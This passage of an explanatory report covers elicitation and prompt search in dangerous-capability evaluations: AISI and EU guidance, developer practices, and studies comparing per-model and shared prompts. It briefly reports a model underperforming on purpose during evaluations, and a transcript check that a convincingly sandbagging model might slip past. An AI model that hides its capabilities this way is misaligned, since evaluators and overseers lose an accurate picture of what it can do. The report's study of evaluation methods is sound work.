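AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own teams. They should establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep training data out of the test. The practical steps for elicitation include fixing glaring failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms. It also uses elicitation to estimate what people with different levels of skill and computing power could do with a model.

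The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and reduces the risk of both underestimating a model and being deceived by it. The chapter lists prompt engineering as one method, alongside fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and more test-time computation.

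The code requires evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and to test it with the kind of software its users will have. It does not specify a number of prompts or calls, so a developer who expects only amateurs to misuse a model could justify a smaller search than one who expects experts to.

The code is more specific about resources, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should have enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores, and suitable access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. With that access, an evaluator would not have to rely on a black-box prompt search.

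Of these documents, the International Network's guidance supports prompt search most directly. It says evaluators can revise prompts by hand or with "LLM-based prompt optimisation", but does not specify which optimiser to use or how many candidates to test. The guidance builds on a draft standard for automated benchmarks that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

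### What developers do

In their published accounts, developers emphasize other kinds of elicitation more than prompt search. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts per task in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

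Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability evaluations to check for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to a company description that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts covered several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. An evaluator could run the same check on a sample of answers from a failed search, though a model that underperforms convincingly might pass it.

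Neither these measures nor OpenAI's use of maximum reasoning effort is an automated prompt search. Going without one may be sensible for reasoning models, which have gained little from prompt optimisation in several tests. But developers who report a low score should still say how many prompts their evaluators tried, because maximum reasoning effort can't correct a misleading instruction.

### One prompt for all models, or one for each?

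A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, which complicates comparisons between models. When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised prompts for five models, the models' rankings before and after optimisation had a mean correlation of only 0.23. The models, three closed and two with public weights, date from 2024, and the paper identifies them only by letter. Three of the eight datasets were public benchmarks, and the other five came from the software company SAP and included tasks such as extracting details from delivery notes. For each model and dataset, TextGrad used GPT-4o to revise the instruction and kept a revision only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples.

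The order hardly changed when the task was sorting requests to a digital assistant (a correlation of 0.95), but it partly reversed when the models answered customers' questions as consultants (−0.40). When a second optimiser chose worked examples as well as instructions, the mean correlation for the three public benchmarks was 0.36.

Some of this reordering is probably noise. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, four of the five models scored between 95.0% and 97.4% before optimisation, and all five scored between 94.8% and 97.2% afterwards. With 500 test questions, chance could produce a difference of about 2.4 points between two equally good models, so the order of the five models means very little.

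Other changes came from format. The largest gain, from 24.6% to 73.1%, was on the delivery notes, where one model had been returning empty values. On GSM8K, the scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it marked one model wrong when it wrote that Tom had 91 trees left "after 10 years", although 91 was correct. The optimised prompt told the model to put its final answer at the end. An evaluator who had first fixed such problems by hand might have seen less reordering.

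The study has other weaknesses besides its single runs and lack of reasoning models. Its table repeats the optimised GSM8K scores in the rows for MMLU, apparently by mistake, so readers can't check the MMLU ranking. For the task of turning questions into database queries, the test set contained all 56 available examples, including the ones used to optimise the prompt.

The best argument for using the same prompt for every model is that everyone can see and repeat the comparison. Searching separately for each model adds luck, since one search may find a much better prompt than another. It may also favour models whose mistakes the optimiser model is good at diagnosing. A company that plans to use one fixed prompt with whichever model it buys needs the scores for that prompt.

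Using the same prompt for every model can still be unfair, especially if its author wrote it while testing one of them. Grynets and colleagues found that the same change to an application's instructions raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and had no effect on a third. They conclude that a prompt is optimised only for a particular deployment, and they record each model's gain over a baseline prompt. The International Network wants every model scored by the same rules whatever the purpose, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

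An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck in separate searches by testing every winning prompt on every model. With five models, the evaluator runs one search for each, using the same optimiser model and the same number of calls. The evaluator then tests the five winning prompts and the common prompt on all five models with 100 scoring tasks, which takes 3,000 calls, and selects the highest-scoring prompt for each model. A final test of each model's selected prompt and the common prompt on 200 held-out tasks takes up to 2,000 more calls. If the ranking with the common prompt differs from the ranking with the selected prompts by more than chance would explain, the common-prompt ranking suits a buyer with a fixed prompt, while the selected-prompt ranking is better evidence of what the models can do.
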